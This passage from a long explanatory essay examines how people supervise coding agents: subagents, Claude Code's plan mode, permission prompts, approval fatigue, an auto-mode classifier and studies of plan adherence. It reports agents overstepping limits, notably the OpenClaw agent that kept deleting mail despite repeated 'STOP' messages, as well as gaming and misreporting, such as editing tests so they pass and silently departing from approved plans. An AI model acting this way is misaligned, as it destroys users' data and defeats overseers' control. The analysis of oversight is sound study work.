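A probability of 2% may still be too high if the model faces the same choice many times. If it faced the choice independently at each of 30 later calls, the chance of at least one edit to the tests would be about 45%. The real chance is probably lower, because each correct edit in the context makes further correct edits more likely. But compaction may remove the user's sentence, and because Codex's current method leaves an encrypted item in the context, the user may not be able to check whether the sentence has survived. If an edit must never happen, the user would do better to add a hook as well.

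### Do subagents bring the layers back?

Many agents now divide their work among several contexts. One agent, the orchestrator, hands parts of a job to others, called subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance" that takes a task and returns only the result. When the orchestrator plans and the subagents act, the arrangement looks a lot like a planner with layers beneath it.

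An orchestrator with subagents partly resembles a layered robot. A subagent that starts with a fresh context doesn't receive the orchestrator's reasoning or history. The orchestrator influences it mainly through the message that sets the task, and also through any files the orchestrator has already changed. A person who replaced that message would replace most of the orchestrator's contribution, much as if they had replaced a robot's plan. Claude Code starts subagents through a tool call, so a hook could hold or rewrite the message. How far this separates the agents into layers depends on whether they share a model, whether they exchange free text and whether the harness enforces limits on them.

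Agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes. prg-sh's *Claude Code Subagents*, third-party notes on the product as of about May 2026, lists one built-in subagent that searches code with Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, and another that does research for plans with the main agent's model. If the shop's orchestrator asked a subagent on the same model to check its argument about outdated tests, the subagent might well accept the argument. A different model might be more likely to object, but using one doesn't by itself create a boundary.

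Instructions to a subagent are free text, so they can include the orchestrator's earlier reasoning. The delivery robot's top layer could send only coordinates and a limit on steps, not its reasons. If an orchestrator mistakenly writes that the tests are out of date and that the subagent should change them, the subagent starts work with that mistake in its context. Claude Code also allows a type of subagent called a fork, which begins with a copy of the whole conversation, so it doesn't even start with a fresh context.

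The reply is free text too. Only the subagent's final message returns, which Anthropic considers a benefit because the intermediate calls don't fill up the main conversation. A supervisor who reads only the main conversation therefore sees a summary, which may leave out the point at which the subagent changed its approach. A subagent that plans and acts in its own context is also a single-model agent, so everything said about *M* applies to it.

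Enforced limits make the biggest difference. Anthropic lets each subagent have its own tools and permissions, and both of the subagents that prg-sh describes have read-only tools. If the orchestrator told one of them to change the tests, the subagent would have no tool to do it with. But the limit works at the tool call and applies to one agent at a time. A read-only subagent could correctly report the workaround in the shop's invoice code, and the orchestrator, which still has editing tools, could read the report and change the two tests anyway. Preventing that would require limits on the orchestrator too. Some research designs do this by separating planning from acting in software.

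## Approving a plan before the agent acts: Claude Code's plan mode

A subagent with read-only tools cannot change the shop's tests, whatever its instructions. Claude Code's plan mode puts the main agent in a similar state for the first part of a job. The agent reads the code, writes a plan and waits for the user's approval before it edits anything. Of the common features of coding agents, this one most resembles a robot's planner passing a plan to the sequencer.

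How closely plan mode resembles a layered robot depends on whether the agent can act before the user approves the plan and whether it has to follow the plan afterwards. Anthropic enforces the wait for approval much more strictly than it enforces following the plan.

### From Shift+Tab to the first edit

A user enters plan mode by pressing Shift+Tab until the status bar shows it, or by starting a message with `/plan`. The model can also enter it without being asked, by calling a tool. The harness then adds instructions to the context. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, found that these instructions divide the work into four phases: understanding the request, designing an approach, reviewing it and writing the final plan. While planning, the model can read files, run shell commands to explore the code and ask the user questions.

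The model writes the plan in a markdown file, which is plain text with simple formatting marks and has no structure that a program could follow. When it has finished writing, it calls a tool to leave plan mode. The tool reads the plan from the file, since the call doesn't contain it, and the harness shows the plan to the user, who can press Ctrl+G to edit it in a text editor.

As of November 2026, Anthropic lists three usual answers on the approval screen. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The user can instead approve the plan but review each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell the model what to change. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but it approves the plan when this screen is open, so a user who wants to leave without approving has to press Esc first.

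The user can ask for changes in plain words, which a TaskBoard user could not do, and the model writes a new plan to match. Ronacher does this without plan mode. He has the model put its questions in a file, answers them in his editor and repeats this until he is reasonably happy. He concluded that a user could get behaviour similar to plan mode with a short prompt, except for the approval screen, which only the harness can show.

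### What keeps the agent read-only

When Ronacher looked at the implementation of plan mode in December 2025, he found that the file-editing tools were still available, though he had assumed that the mode made tools read-only. The model used one of them to write the plan. To prevent other edits, the harness relied mainly on reminders added to the context, including the sentence "you MUST NOT make any edits", with an exception for the plan file. As far as he could tell, nothing else enforced the rule. Such a reminder influences what the model writes but does not block a tool call that violates it.

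Ronacher's case may have been unusual, though, because he normally ran Claude Code with all permissions granted, and Anthropic's later documentation makes an exception for such sessions. He also recalled that plan mode used to ask for his approval "all the time" because it had not inherited his permissions, which suggests that some ordinary permission checks did operate during planning.

In late September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* stated that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan. By late November, the page included an exception for interactive terminal sessions where "bypass permissions", a mode that runs nearly every call without asking, is available. The exception applies even when that mode is off, provided the user started the session with it among the choices.

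Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, but does not give the number that went on to use plan mode. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a course lesson apparently from mid-2026, teaches engineers that Claude cannot edit files until they accept the plan. At least according to the November documentation, this is wrong for users who have bypass permissions available.

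Shell commands need separate treatment because a command can overwrite a file just as an editing tool can. The November documentation gives three cases:

- If bypass permissions are available in an interactive terminal session, neither the classifier nor a prompt normally applies to a command during planning.
- If auto mode is available, the classifier reviews commands by default, apart from a few dangerous deletions with their own rules.
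- Otherwise, the harness asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only list.

By default, program code prevents edits, but the classifier judges most commands. This is still much stronger than a reminder in the context, because the model that wrote a command no longer decides alone whether to obey the rule.

### What the user's approval does

Once the user approves the plan, the harness switches from plan mode to the chosen permission mode and lets the model start editing. The plan is then text that the model reads along with the rest of its context. Anthropic does not describe any step where the harness checks the model's tool calls against the approved plan.

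The classifier doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic says the classifier blocks actions that escalate beyond the user's request, target unrecognised infrastructure or appear to result from hostile content. An action can do none of these things and still be outside the plan. Suppose the shop's user approves a plan to correct `prices.py` and remove the old workaround from the invoice code, but the agent later edits the two tests instead. The edit is reversible, stays inside the project folder and serves the request to make the tests pass, so the classifier probably wouldn't block it.

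The approval screen also combines two decisions. A user who chooses the auto mode answer accepts the plan and, with the same keypress, gives up reviewing the edits. If the session started with bypass permissions enabled, this answer removes almost all further prompts. The user may well feel safe because the plan looks good, but from then on nobody checks whether the agent follows it.

In the gas-transfer software, each task in the robot's plan corresponded to one top-level routine in the sequencer, so deleting a task would have left the sequencer with no instruction to start that routine. A line in a markdown plan file isn't tied to a routine. If the user deletes the line "remove the workaround", the model may still remove the workaround because of what it reads in the code. The link to routines also limited the robot's plans to tasks that engineers had programmed in advance, whereas a plan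 file can describe a repair that nobody has made before.

An optional setting in Claude Code lets the user clear the planning conversation from the context when approving the plan. This makes Claude Code a little more like the layered robots because, as in the shop example, a plan has more influence once the old reasoning and history are gone. But new results start filling the context immediately, and the model loses anything it learned during planning but left out of the plan file.

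### What a 39% rejection rate says about reading

If the agent doesn't have to follow the plan, approval is mainly useful for catching mistakes before work starts, and that depends on people reading the plan properly. In the August announcement, Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, and took the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

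At that rate, users send back about two plans for every three they approve, so the plan screen isn't a formality. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to improve it. A user who asks for two small changes and then approves the third version has rejected 67% of the plans they saw, possibly without finding a serious mistake. Anthropic's course lesson encourages this by telling engineers to keep revising until a colleague who never saw the conversation could carry out the plan. Some rejections may also come from users who didn't want a plan, because the model can enter plan mode by itself. The announcement doesn't define a rejection or give the number of plans counted.

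The rate also doesn't show which plans people reject. In an invented example, 30 of 100 plans have a serious flaw. Careful readers might reject 27 of the flawed plans and 12 of the sound ones. Readers who reject 39% of plans regardless of quality would reject about 12 flawed plans and 27 sound ones. Both groups reject 39% of the plans, but the careful readers approve only 3 flawed plans, while the careless ones approve about 18. To tell the groups apart, someone would have to know beforehand which plans are flawed.

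### An experiment with flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed results from 248 people, recruited through the crowd-work site Prolific, who each did six everyday tasks with an assistant in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared and is far behind the models in today's agents. Its plans were sound for setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan, but flawed for exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair.

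The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan, another could intervene during execution, a third could do both and the last could do neither. Editing meant adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. During execution, participants saw each proposed action and could let it proceed, comment on it or specify a different one, but they could no longer change the plan.

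Everyone also had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. He and colleagues counted trust as "calibrated" if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. For the three tasks with sound initial plans, between 75% and 97% of each group had calibrated trust. For the other three, between 3% and 27% did.

Participants seem hardly to have distinguished good plans from bad ones. For the two groups who couldn't edit, the published figures imply that participants trusted both flawed and sound plans about 87% of the time. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and trust in it was only 0.06.

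The currency task shows how a flaw could escape notice. The customer wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The assistant turned each main step into only one action, so it always missed a transaction. Nobody got a correct result from the unedited plan, yet 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it. The plan covered everything the customer had asked for, so a reader would have had to remember the rule about steps and actions, which a tutorial had explained, to see the problem.

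Calibrated trust is a harsh measure in one respect, because it depends on the experts' rating of the plan and not on the outcome. The credit-card plan counted as flawed, but the assistant still succeeded 78% of the time without human involvement, so people who trusted the plan were often right about the result. The Japan plan was sound, but the assistant succeeded only 6% of the time on its own. It kept choosing an itinerary that didn't match the request, a problem people could not have found by reading the plan, however carefully.

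Editing raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the quality of all three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and success in setting the alarm fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Intervening during execution raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. He et al. conclude that involvement in execution brings steadier benefits than involvement in planning, although the trip was the only task with a statistically significant improvement. Averaged over the six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly changed the success rate. Taking part in both stages also required more mental effort.

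The success rates are a poor guide to how a coding agent performs in 2026. The finding that people trust well-organised plans may well still hold, because it concerns people rather than the model. But a developer reading a plan for their own code knows more about the subject than a crowd worker moving imaginary money, and has more to lose. A task with a handful of actions is also much easier to supervise during execution than one with hundreds.

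### How often agents keep to a plan

Two studies from 2026 measured what happens to a plan after execution starts. Neither tested Claude Code or plans that a user had approved, but in both, the agent received the plan as text.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing bugs in real software projects, with four models. The standard instructions contained a four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and validate the fix. Liu and colleagues then removed, added or reordered steps to see what the models would do. They scored each run on three quantities:

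- Coverage, *c*, is the share of the planned steps that occur at all.
- Order, *o*, is the largest number of steps whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned steps.
- Fidelity, *f*, is the number of planned kinds of step divided by the number of all kinds, planned or observed.

The overall score is the geometric mean, (*c* × *o* × *f*)^(1/3). For example, an agent that finds the code, fixes it and submits the result has skipped two of the four steps. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its score is about 0.63.

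When the plan included a closing summary, Devstral-small, a small coding model, scored an average of 0.89 in runs that failed to fix the bug and 0.92 in runs that fixed it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.78 and 0.81, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.73 and 0.76. All three scored nearly the same under the standard plan. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.44 to 0.68, but it also produced malformed tool calls in 413 runs, so its low scores were not entirely due to a failure to follow the plan.

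The researchers removed the reproduction step from the plan, much like a user deleting a line. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote the reproduction test anyway, though less consistently than when they had no plan. When the plan put reproduction after the fix, Devstral-small still tended to do it first. Repeating the plan every five steps improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance and raised the success of all four models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average.

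In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own plans, which is closer to plan mode. Three openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, worked on household chores in ALFWorld, tasks on websites and software repairs. In one condition, each model received its plan as text and then ran an ordinary ReAct loop. A program checked whether all the checkable steps occurred in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

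Only 12% to 25% of runs kept to the plan on software repairs, compared with 22% to 27% on ALFWorld, and 28% to 45% and 42% to 68% on two sets of website tasks. Runs kept to long plans least often. With Qwen on software repairs, the share fell from 22% for plans of four or five steps to 6% for plans of eight to ten.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and the program's agreement with them was weak (a kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two people agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35). If people can't agree on whether a run followed its plan, a supervisor can't expect a clear answer either. The decline with length is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

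The study also tested using separate programs to carry out the plan, which plan mode does not do. One program followed a fixed plan, and another let the model revise the remaining steps after each step. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Model | Plan only as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Revisable plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
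| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 54% | 55% | 66% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 15% | 52% | 55% |
| Software repair | DeepSeek-V4 | 36% | 37% | 40% |
| Software repair | Qwen3.6 | 22% | 30% | 24% |
| Software repair | Gemma-4 | 13% | 25% | 17% |

Enforcing the plan helped in every row, though sometimes by only a point. On WebArena's website tasks, however, a fixed plan cut DeepSeek's success rate from 47% to 37%. The gain that Oota and colleagues highlight, from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek on ALFWorld, came from a program that tried several plans and picked the best run. Much of that gain may come from the extra attempts. Gemma gained about as much on ALFWorld, from 15% to 60%, with a program that divided the task into subgoals.

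### When the facts change after approval

A low adherence score is not necessarily bad. The agent writes its plan before it has run the tests or seen how the code responds, so it should drop a step that turns out to be pointless, whereas the earliest planning robots carried on with such steps.

The studies partly support this. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test for easy bugs and followed the plan more closely for hard ones. Liu and colleagues found 4 to 16 bugs per model that the model consistently fixed only without the plan. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept revising its fix to satisfy that test. The models may also have remembered some of the answers from training. Still, all four models did worse overall without a plan. The currency exchange failed because the assistant had no way to add a second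 action to a step.

So an agent should be able to depart from its plan, but that doesn't justify doing so without telling anyone. In the shop, the agent was right to reconsider when the three invoice tests failed, but it drew the wrong conclusion. The user had approved only the original plan and could have corrected the mistake.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, takes account of this difference. Its instructions for judging adherence include a separate analysis of how well the agent followed any revised plan. An agent can therefore score well if it replans openly, but not if it silently drops a required step, even if the final result is good. The 12% to 68% range from Oota and colleagues doesn't separate sensible changes from careless ones.

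Anthropic's course lesson applies the same idea in practice. The engineer commits the approved plan to the project's records, and a later review compares the finished changes with it. If the implementation departs from the plan, the engineer or the agent updates the plan in the same commit, and a hook can enforce this. The reviewer then sees the departure before the code goes into use, which is soon enough for most code but would be too late for a command that deletes customer data.

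A team could also make part of the plan binding. The lesson's sample plan lists the files that will change, and ordinary code can check an edit against that list, though not against a sentence about strategy. This goes beyond what Anthropic recommends, but a hook could let the agent edit the listed files freely and prompt the user before it edits any other. The shop's list would contain `prices.py` and the invoice code. The agent could change how it repairs either of them, but the hook would prompt the user if the agent tried to edit the tests.

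## Approving each tool call: permission prompts in Claude Code

In call approval, a person accepts or rejects one tool call before the harness runs it. A hook that pauses an edit to an unlisted file and prompts the user about it is a small case of this. Call approval used to be the normal way to supervise Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced the automated alternative, describes default settings that required the user's approval for every file write and shell command.

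A rejected call does not run, whereas the agent can depart from a plan after a person has approved it. Call approval is limited by how much a person can tell from a single call and how many calls they can read before they stop paying attention.

### How the harness holds a call

When the model writes a tool call, the harness checks it before running it. According to Anthropic, the harness runs hooks first, then applies the user's rules in the order deny, ask, allow. A deny rule blocks the call, and an allow rule lets it through without asking the user. If the call matches an ask rule, or if nothing else has decided it, the harness shows the call to the user and waits for an answer. Anthropic tells developers who build on the same software that this wait can last indefinitely. The model does nothing in the meantime, because it has finished writing and won't receive new text until the harness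 sends it.

A user who answers No can add a comment. Anthropic explains that the harness passes the comment to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the model keeps working. A No without a comment normally ends the turn.

If the user refuses a tool call, it doesn't run, because only the harness can run it and no argument in the model's context can override the user's answer. The prompt stops all work until someone replies, as the robot arm's question does before each action.

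But a refusal covers only one call. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people distinguish between rejecting an action and rejecting an approach. In Claude Code a user can explain the difference in the comment, but the harness enforces only the No.

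### The same command under two plans

Suppose the shop's agent asks to run `rm -r invoices/2025`, which would delete the folder of last year's invoices. In one run, the user asked it to move old invoices to an archive. The agent copied the folder at step 3, compared the copies with the originals at step 12, and asks at step 23 to delete the originals. In another run, the user asked it to make some failing tests pass. The agent found at step 3 that the 2025 invoices contain wrongly rounded totals, and by step 23 it has concluded that deleting them will make the tests pass.

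Approving the same command tidies up in the first run and destroys the shop's records in the second. Anyone who knows the shell can tell what the command does, but the reason for it is somewhere in the previous 22 steps.

Commands that look harmless have the same problem as deletions, so a cautious user can't avoid it by refusing every deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80 the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both.

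*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions if the prompt includes the history. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the violation.

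Eighty volunteers, 20 per version of the prompt, each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and two-thirds of those violations depended on earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
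| The user's original instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The advantage of the joined statement over the plain log is less certain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, 7 of 30 were approved with either version, so the joined statement didn't help in the cases where an ordinary prompt omits the most.

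The extra information also took longer to read. At 38.6 seconds per decision, a person would need more than two hours to review a run of 200 calls, compared with about 54 minutes at 16.3 seconds. A developer who had followed the run from the start would probably be faster than a volunteer seeing each scenario for the first time, but few people would accept even half that delay.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

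In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Anthropic took the August figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and pointed to the much higher rejection rate for plans.

A careful reader might also approve 97% of prompts, or more, if nearly all the calls are safe. Figures from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, give a rough idea of how rare dangerous calls are: the automated reviewer blocks something in about 10% of sessions there. If every session contained 50 prompts, and each session with a block had only one, about one call in 500 would deserve a refusal. A person who refused exactly those calls would approve 99.8% of prompts. On these assumptions, real users refuse many more calls than they would if they refused only the dangerous ones.

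Developers who refuse tool calls probably have reasons other than danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task. 54% said they step in when its approach is wrong or overcomplicated, and only 34% when a command is risky or destructive. An approval rate combines all these refusals and doesn't show how many dangerous calls were approved.

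Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that they find them tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of those who use Claude Code in a terminal have written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. Some of these users may be working in an isolated environment where skipping prompts is reasonable. Either way, the 97% covers only the prompts that people still see.

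### One dangerous command before 1,053 testers

To measure attention, a researcher has to know which commands people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The displayed command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

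The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. So 110 commands got past both, and a tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people at different stages rather than tracking one person over time. It is unclear from the announcement whether the command's timing was randomized. Still, fatigue would produce a drop of this size.

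The study's artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little reason to protect the machine. Developers at work may be more careful because they have something to lose, or less careful because they have deadlines and nobody is evaluating them. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, but the announcement gives no figure for how often the testers refused safe ones.

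Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It paid for the study, published it in the post that made auto mode the default, and sells models that are more useful if customers can leave them running for hours. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that it would probably remain in a fairer test, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often developers in general notice danger.

### Three chances to catch a harmful plan

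A harmful plan often needs several calls, which gives the user several chances to stop it. If each chance succeeds with a probability of 0.136 and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of three succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.136)³ ≈ 0.355

So three prompts would catch a little over 35% of such plans, and the other 65% or so would go through.

Even that is probably too optimistic, because the same person answers all three prompts with the same idea of what the agent is doing. A user who has approved the first call has less reason to question the second, which looks like more of what they just allowed. In the extreme case, 13.6% of people would notice every dangerous command and everyone else would notice none, so three prompts would catch no more than a single prompt would. Fatigue also lowers the detection rate. At the 5% found late in a session, three independent chances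 would catch only about 14%.

The experiment suggests that even two different reviewers don't fail independently. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of those if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they refused 6. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

### Approval fatigue in independent studies

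Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar habits, though mostly by asking people about them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet or connected tools (36%), and the least common was reading passwords and other secrets (21%).

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some actions without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). The habit was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might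 both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

In the survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference, because a tool that learned its rules from tired users would build their inattention into those rules.

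Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may well overstate how carefully they read. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, observed decisions instead. Participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, for example by reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

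That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and the volunteers who saw only a short description in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of forbidden requests. The studies differ in their participants, tasks and wording, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But much of the gap could be explained by how often participants saw something they should refuse. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study deserved a refusal, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's did, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. People who keep finding requests to refuse have a reason to keep reading them. Coding agents mostly ask for permission to do sensible things, so their users are rarely reminded to read carefully.

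### Handing the review to a classifier

Anthropic responded to these habits by making auto mode the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. In late October, the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit them inside the project folder without review, since the user can inspect those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that is designed to err towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any call it flags.

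The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore has less information about where things came from, but it still has more history than an ordinary prompt shows. Before judging the deletion of `invoices/2025`, it could read the user's request and check whether the agent had issued a copy command twenty steps earlier.

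Anthropic says the classifier misses some harmful actions. In its first tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. In its August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

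Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result, but it is weaker. Anthropic's safety systems flagged some sessions from May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Nobody assigned users to the two modes at random, and a model graded the harm. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

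Simon Willison, a software developer, discussed the announcement on his blog on 8 August. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but noted that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages.

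### What remains for the person

When the classifier has blocked three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user sees far fewer prompts this way, but each one follows several calls that one model proposed and another blocked, possibly hours into a run that nobody was watching. The engineers on NASA's gas-transfer system kept up by checking it several times a day, but a developer who leaves an agent running overnight has to catch up on the whole run at once.

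Showing people the right cases doesn't guarantee that they will refuse them. In another arm of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Some of these were mild, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, but people also approved 43% of the requests to read private messages.

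The user can also set limits before the run starts. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every permission mode, including bypass, so they still work when the user has stopped watching. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions to auto mode, and the classifier is supposed to enforce them even if a user asks for an exception. Restricted credentials and sandboxes set similar limits from outside the harness.

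People seem reluctant to commit themselves in advance, though. Yan had a third group write a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with 59.6% for people who had set no rules and were asked about each action. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, but the difference was similar when they were excluded.

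For private information, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action and no necessary one, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. The others couldn't have known this beforehand, and it was reasonable to keep their options open. Software developers may find it easier to commit to "never". In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of administrator rights. They could write both refusals as deny rules.

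A rule is no better than a tired user at distinguishing tool calls by the agent's purpose. If the shop's owner forbids agents to delete anything under `invoices`, the harness will refuse `rm -r invoices/2025` in both runs, and somebody will have to remove the duplicates by hand after the archive job.

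## Stop commands and standing instructions: the OpenClaw inbox and the Replit database

A deny rule is crude, but the harness enforces it for as long as the agent runs. Many users rely instead on telling the agent at the start what it must not do, or on watching it work and saying "stop" if something goes wrong. In two widely reported incidents, an agent deleted its user's data even though the user had told it not to act without permission.

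### Three minutes of messages to an agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running it on a Mac mini and messaging it from her phone. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check her main inbox too. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

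The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes the screenshot she published. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing shell commands throughout. One command was labelled the "nuclear option" in a comment and would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Another comment was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

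Accounts of the damage vary. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) gives a figure of more than 200 emails, while a conference speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails. The agent wrote to Yue afterwards that it had "trashed and archived" hundreds. Archived emails still exist, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so "deleted" may overstate the loss.

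### How a long inbox can remove an instruction

Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it filled the context and triggered compaction, and that the summary that replaced the older text left out her instruction to wait.

Some invented numbers show why weeks of testing might not have revealed this. Suppose the context holds 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) and each email takes up 400. A test inbox of 50 emails uses 20,000 tokens, so the harness never needs to compact anything. An inbox of 3,000 emails uses 1.2 million, which requires at least five compactions. If each one preserves the instruction with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it survives all five is:

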